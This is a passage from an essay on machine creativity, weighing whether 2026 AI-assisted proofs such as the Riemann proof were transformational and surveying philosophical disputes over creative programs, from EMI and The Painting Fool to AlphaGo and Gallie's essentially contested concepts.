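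Their argument from probability is weak. A long series of likely steps can lead to a very unlikely result. If each of 1,000 steps has a probability of 0.9, the whole series has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁶. AlphaGo also shows that a model of human choices need not confine the system that contains it. Its search could override the policy network because it had another way to evaluate moves, and an agent that can run Lean can similarly check its proofs. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models whose further training has pushed them away from human patterns. That exception may cover many models, since companies now train them with rewards for correct answers as well as on human text.

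So the argument does not establish that agents *cannot* transform a field, though most of the autumn's results do not seem to have done so. Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof for Navier–Stokes followed what Tao called one of the "expected paths". They had a computer build an approximate solution of a special kind and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Their earlier result, with an outside force, extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao (2026) described as one of the major promising approaches. The method builds a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples, which the slower parts of the flow amplify until the ripples dominate. Tao called the extension "a remarkable achievement", but a result can be remarkable without changing the rules of the subject. OpenAI's October results answered questions already in the literature, and nobody has shown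 that many of them needed new concepts.

The Riemann proof is a better candidate. It descends from Sergei Stepanov's new way of proving a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. His method limits how many points a curve can have by finding a polynomial that is zero many times at each point. The number of times is called the multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if every point is a zero of multiplicity 10, there can be at most 100 points.

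Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. According to Alpöge, Claude's idea was to imitate multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry certain highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. For the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this idea alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

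Experts have emphasised different aspects of the proof. In the coverage Torres summarises, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discuss what its new ideas might make possible in number theory, while Filippo Nuccio stresses that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. These assessments are compatible. The proof is clearly at least combinational in Boden's sense, because theta lifts and Stepanov's method were both familiar. It may also have given number theorists a working substitute for something they thought the whole numbers lacked.

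The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not change the basic rules of mathematics. This does not settle whether it was transformational, because the same is true of nearly every theorem that people have proved in the past century, and if it ruled out transformation, no proof in ordinary mathematics could be transformational. As with AlphaGo, the space that might have changed is the narrower one of methods that experts think of using.

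Even if it did change, Franceschelli and Musolesi could point out that their claim was about agents, whereas Alpöge steered Claude for weeks. He credits Claude with the decisive step and himself with the direction, and he is the only witness to most of the work. He also works for the company that makes Claude, though praising its contribution somewhat diminishes his own.

Number theorists will be able to say more once they can follow the argument. If chains of theta lifts turn out to be useful for problems unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, Claude will have helped to introduce a new method. The case for transformation will be much weaker if the simplified proof no longer needs these chains.

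## Why a working program starts new arguments

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ended any doubt that a machine could help settle a great mathematical problem. People then began to argue about whether a proof that nobody understands counts as a solution, and whether the real creativity lay in asking the question. The earlier programs had a similar effect.

| Case | Question | What the work settled | Dispute that followed |
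|---|---|---|---|
| BACON and Copycat | Is discovery a search by rules? | Simple rules can lead from a table of planetary data to Kepler's law, and a program can change how it describes a problem | Did the programmers do the hard part by choosing the data and the concepts? |
| Wiggins's version of conceptual spaces | Is changing the rules a separate kind of creativity? | A change of rules can be the result of a search one level up | How can anyone tell which rules a creator was following? |
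| Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI) | Is convincing music enough? | A program can write short pieces that listeners take for Bach's or Chopin's | How much of the effect comes from the composers it copies? |
| The Painting Fool | Does creativity depend on what the audience believes? | A program can make choices for reasons that people can check | Is it honest for a program to talk of moods and decisions? |
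| Drawing robots | Can a machine's work be its own? | Robots can develop ways of drawing that nobody designed | Does this count if the robots neither intend nor judge their drawings? |
| Language models that rhyme | Does making meaning require an immaterial mind? | At least one model often chooses a rhyme before it writes the line | Does the line mean anything to the model? |
| Image generators | Is novelty that comes from a network's limits creative? | Those limits explain most of what is new in small networks' pictures | Is this creativity, combination or error? |
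| AlphaGo and the proofs of 2026 | Can a machine find what experts have missed? | It can, in Go and in mathematics | Must a creator also find the problem, or make the answer intelligible? |

### Arguments that ended

Working programs did end some arguments. In 2009 Boden described people, including otherwise hard-headed scientists, who thought a computer could not even produce work that *appeared* creative. She replied that this was a factual claim, and mistaken. One of her examples was a program that had designed a three-dimensional silicon chip about 25 years earlier. The chip won a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to someone skilled in the field.

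Colton and Wiggins list other cases in which people treated a program's work as they would a person's. HR's theorems appeared in the mathematical literature, a program called Ludi invented a board game that people paid for, and another program improvised jazz alongside professional musicians. The sales are the weakest evidence, since people may buy such things out of curiosity, and Colton and Wiggins mention anecdotal reports that players admired Ludi's games more because a computer had invented them. A patent or a published theorem is better evidence, because somebody had to check that the result was new.

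By 1994 even Bringsjord, who firmly denied that a computer could really be creative, accepted that one could appear to be. He answered Boden's question about this with "Yes, obviously!" By his account, Boden's own yes was more guarded.

This argument could end because the sceptics had named something they said no program would ever do, and both sides could recognise it when a program did it. The argument against dualism has no such test because, as McGregor and colleagues noticed, anyone who accepts that a computer is creative has already rejected dualism. An account of why programs start new arguments should therefore also explain why they sometimes settle one.

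### Exact versions of vague ideas

Programmers cannot put a vague idea into a program, so they replace it with an exact one, and people who meant something else then object. For example, Chen counted an image generator as creative if it did more than copy its training images, and Creative Bloq replied that an artist also needs something to say. Similarly, once Wiggins had stated Boden's scheme exactly, transformation looked like a kind of exploration, and Boden had to say more carefully how the two differed.

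Such objections can be useful because anyone who rejects the exact version has to say what it leaves out. For instance, once the Sussex robots had met Bird and Stokes's two conditions for minimal creativity, it became obvious that the conditions did not require the ability to judge the drawings.

But in several cases nobody objected to a definition. Cope was not trying to define creativity, and AlphaGo's designers had to specify only what counts as winning at Go. Experts have vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. People accepted the results of Cope's program and AlphaGo but disagreed about what followed from them.

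Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that creativity is too vague to test. In *On the Future of Computers and Creativity*, McCormack and d'Inverno report the view that it would be hard to define anything that really counted as evidence of a creative computer. If that were so, sceptics could not have evidence that a computer lacked creativity either.

### Raising the standard

AI researchers often complain about the "AI effect", in which people say that a task requires intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide that it never did. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, Bozenhard discusses an early program that could provoke this reaction, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1956. It proved most of the theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was more elegant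 than the published one. Sceptics who had said that a machine can never do anything new could respond by raising the standard for what counts as "really new". Bozenhard thinks this would be unfair, because most people would call a person creative for finding the same proof.

Sceptics can reasonably reply that a failed test can reveal what they meant all along. Suppose a teacher sets a vocabulary test to find out who knows French, and a pupil passes by memorising the answer sheet. The teacher may set a different test without raising the standard, which was always knowledge of French. Hofstadter was in a similar position when EMI's mazurka moved him. He could still value Chopin's music as a message from another soul, but he could no longer use his own response to tell whether a piece came from one.

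This reply is easy to abuse, since anyone can claim afterwards to have meant something else. It is more believable if somebody made the new demand before machines met the old one, and if the critic also applies it to people. Jefferson insisted decades before EMI that a machine's concerto would have to come from thoughts and emotions, so nobody invented that demand to exclude EMI. The demand that a machine find its own problems is also old, but nearly every mathematician would fail its strongest form.

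The AI effect also cannot explain why some people call a machine creative after it succeeds. After losing to AlphaGo, Lee Sedol said, "Surely AlphaGo is creative." The effect doesn't explain disputes among people who have no wish to protect human creativity from machines, either. Wiggins helped found the field of computational creativity, and he still thought Boden's account of transformation needed correcting. The researchers who disagree about whether an image generator's locality comes from its design or its training images are all trying to explain the same networks.

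### Learning how it works

Perhaps people stop calling a process creative once they can explain it. Boden took this worry seriously in her précis, using the hoverfly as her example. The fly heads straight for a mate in mid-air by following a fixed rule that converts the angle at which the target approaches into an angle of turn. The rule treats whatever the fly sees as having the size and speed of another hoverfly, and the fly cannot correct its course on the way. An observer might credit the fly with goals and determination, but it is hard to go on admiring its mind after learning about the rule. Calling an idea creative normally includes admiring it, so explaining human creativity might seem to threaten it in the same way.

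Boden answers that we lose respect for the fly because its mind is much simpler than we had imagined. Explanations of human thought tend to show that it is more complex than we had imagined, so they can increase our respect.

The other cases mostly support her. When researchers looked inside Claude and found that it had chosen a rhyme in advance, the couplet seemed more like a poet's work. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's method before the match, and Lee still called the program creative. The complaint about the Riemann proof is that people cannot yet explain it. But we do think less of EMI when we learn that it takes the order of its chords from the composers' own scores, and less of an image generator when we learn that it matches small patches by appearance.

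Researchers could test the two views by asking people to rate the creativity of the same picture, shown with no explanation, with an account of a simple process, or with an equally long account of an intricate one. If both accounts lowered the ratings, that would suggest that explanation itself makes the picture seem less creative. If only the account of the simple process lowered them, that would support Boden's view.

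McGregor and colleagues point out that people forgive human creators for keeping their methods secret, and even treat the mystery as a virtue when they call someone a "genius", but do not accept the same vagueness from a computer. This double standard is partly reasonable. We know roughly how much music a person can memorise, whereas a program could store everything Chopin wrote, so we have more reason to ask where its mazurkas come from.

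### One contested concept or several concepts

Colton thinks we should expect the arguments to continue. In *Yeah, But is It?*, Colton calls creativity an essentially contested concept and adds that we need to disagree about it because the disagreement drives change.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He observes that people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils normally agree about what "painted in oils" means, whereas people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may not agree about what "work of art" means. To show how such a dispute could be reasonable, he imagines a bowling game with no points or judges, in which the champions are the team that plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each has supporters who call it the champions, and no general rule could decide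 between them.

On Gallie's account, an essentially contested concept has to meet several conditions:

- It praises an achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, which people can rank in different orders of importance.
- New circumstances can change what counts as achieving it, in ways that nobody can predict.
- The people who use the concept know that others use it differently, and defend their own use against them.

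A merely confused word could meet these conditions too, so Gallie adds two more. All sides must accept the authority of the same original example, just as the bowling teams all learned from the same admired players. It must also be plausible that their rivalry helps to maintain or improve what that example achieved.

Creativity fits Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts fairly well. "Creative" is usually a compliment, and people disagree about how much the product, the process and the maker matter. Gallie's own examples include art, where he says some people emphasise the work, others the audience's response and others the artist's aim. The arguments over EMI and The Painting Fool divide people in much the same way. Nearly everyone accepts Mozart and Kepler as examples of creative people. The disagreement has also had some benefits. Colton treats each reason people give for denying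 that software is creative as something to fix in the next version, and this led to several of The Painting Fool's abilities.

However, Gallie means disputes that no argument can resolve, and many of the disputes about these programs can be resolved. For example, experiments can test whether a model plans its rhymes. Even a long disagreement may end, as the dispute about appearing creative did.

In a talk abstract published by AI Agora, Wiggins calls Colton's view an "emergency exit" that he does not take. He grants that creativity is subjective and depends heavily on context. He also thinks it belongs to processes rather than things, which makes it even harder to define. But he proposes to list what a creative system should contain and how it should behave, and to treat the items as hypotheses about human creativity. This is the better course for a researcher, because such hypotheses can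 be tested and found false, and people can learn from the result.

People who disagree about whether a program is creative may also be using the word for different concepts, and a program can satisfy one concept while failing another. Livingston, in *Explicating 'creativity'*, thinks it unlikely that everyone who uses the word shares a single concept. Boden, who cites a count of more than 60 definitions in the psychological literature, denied that creativity is a natural kind, a class of things so alike that one scientific theory could explain them all. Colin (2017) suggests that the rival meanings may reflect the lack of a shared technical language rather than a disagreement about reality.

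This is a good explanation of why AARON and the Sussex robots are so hard to rank. It also explains why it isn't contradictory to praise EMI's mazurkas but deny that EMI is creative.

Gallie considered this possibility. He writes that people keep arguing about concepts such as art and democracy even after somebody points out that they are using the word differently. A rough way to tell whether a dispute is only about a word is to stop using the word. If we say only that AARON's pictures were more varied and that the robots found their own way of drawing, and nobody has anything left to argue about, then the two sides were using one word for two concepts. The dispute over the Riemann proof looks more like the one between Gallie's bowling teams, because mathematicians can agree that the proof is correct and that nobody yet understands it, and still disagree about how much such a proof is worth.

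Neither view covers the disputes about fact. Distinguishing senses of "creative" will not tell anyone whether BACON started from the same data as Kepler.

### Discovering or deciding

According to Gallie, a philosopher faced with a disputed word might discover a meaning that everyone can accept, propose one for people to adopt, or explain why the dispute has to continue. If "creative" has several meanings, answering whether a computer could *really* be creative may require proposing a meaning. Livingston takes this approach, looking for "a good thing to mean" by the word in systematic enquiry. The best definition may depend on its purpose. A psychologist comparing people with programs might want one that does not mention agency, while a court deciding who owns a picture needs to know who was responsible for it.

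For Boden, deciding whether to call a machine creative is a moral decision about whether to accept an obligation to respect its goals. She regarded such "hypothetical moral decision-making about imaginary artificial creatures" as irrelevant to explaining human creativity. But calling something creative does not seem to carry this obligation. Pearson and colleagues note that people, including experts on creativity, call trees and evolution creative while denying that they are conscious agents. Nobody who does so feels bound to respect evolution's goals. We can call a machine creative without first settling the serious question of how we should treat it.

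Bozenhard's account makes machine creativity more a question of fact and less a matter of decision. Bozenhard argues that "creative machine" makes sense, even though Wittgenstein wrote that asking whether a machine can think seems like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. Bozenhard points out that Wittgenstein also compared words to tools, which people can put to new uses, and that many people now call machines creative and mean it literally. Whether a particular machine deserves the word depends on what it contributes to a human practice, such as painting or Go. It must make contributions that make sense to competent participants, and do so reliably, with some independence, and flexibly enough to suit the situation. AlphaGo meets this standard in Go. The image generators that Bozenhard discusses show only "glimpses" of creativity, because they can take part in so little of what painters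 do.

This approach works well for Go, whose players largely agree about what a good contribution is. It is harder to apply to mathematics. People who think mathematics aims at understanding will judge the Riemann proof differently from those who think it aims at establishing truths, and they would have to settle what mathematics is for before they could agree. Such verdicts also go out of date. When ChatGPT was new, Bozenhard described AI's potential contribution to higher mathematics as still limited. But the approach is to judge each system by what it does, so people can apply the same standard to the proofs of 2026.

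*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) proposes ten new requirements derived from a theory of design. A machine must represent its surroundings, choose which part of them to attend to, find something wrong there, act on it, observe what happens and update what it knows. It must also be able to redraw the boundaries of the problem, build large structures out of local steps, let values guide its attention, and live alongside people in a way that preserves their agency and responsibility. Zeng does not require consciousness and treats genuine creativity as a matter of degree. The Painting Fool would meet several requirements, such as observing its results and learning from them, but would do badly on redrawing the problem because it cannot change its aim halfway through a portrait.

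Zeng published the list in June, before the autumn's proofs, so it was not meant to deny those systems credit. The last two requirements don't fit people well. Mozart had no machines to live alongside, and a swindler's ingenious accounts would fail any serious test of values. Zeng presents the requirements as following from the nature of genuine creativity, but these two make more sense as a proposal about the kind of creative machine we should want. We have good reasons to want machines that respect human responsibility, and those reasons apply to a machine that invents a new kind of fraud whether or not we call it creative.
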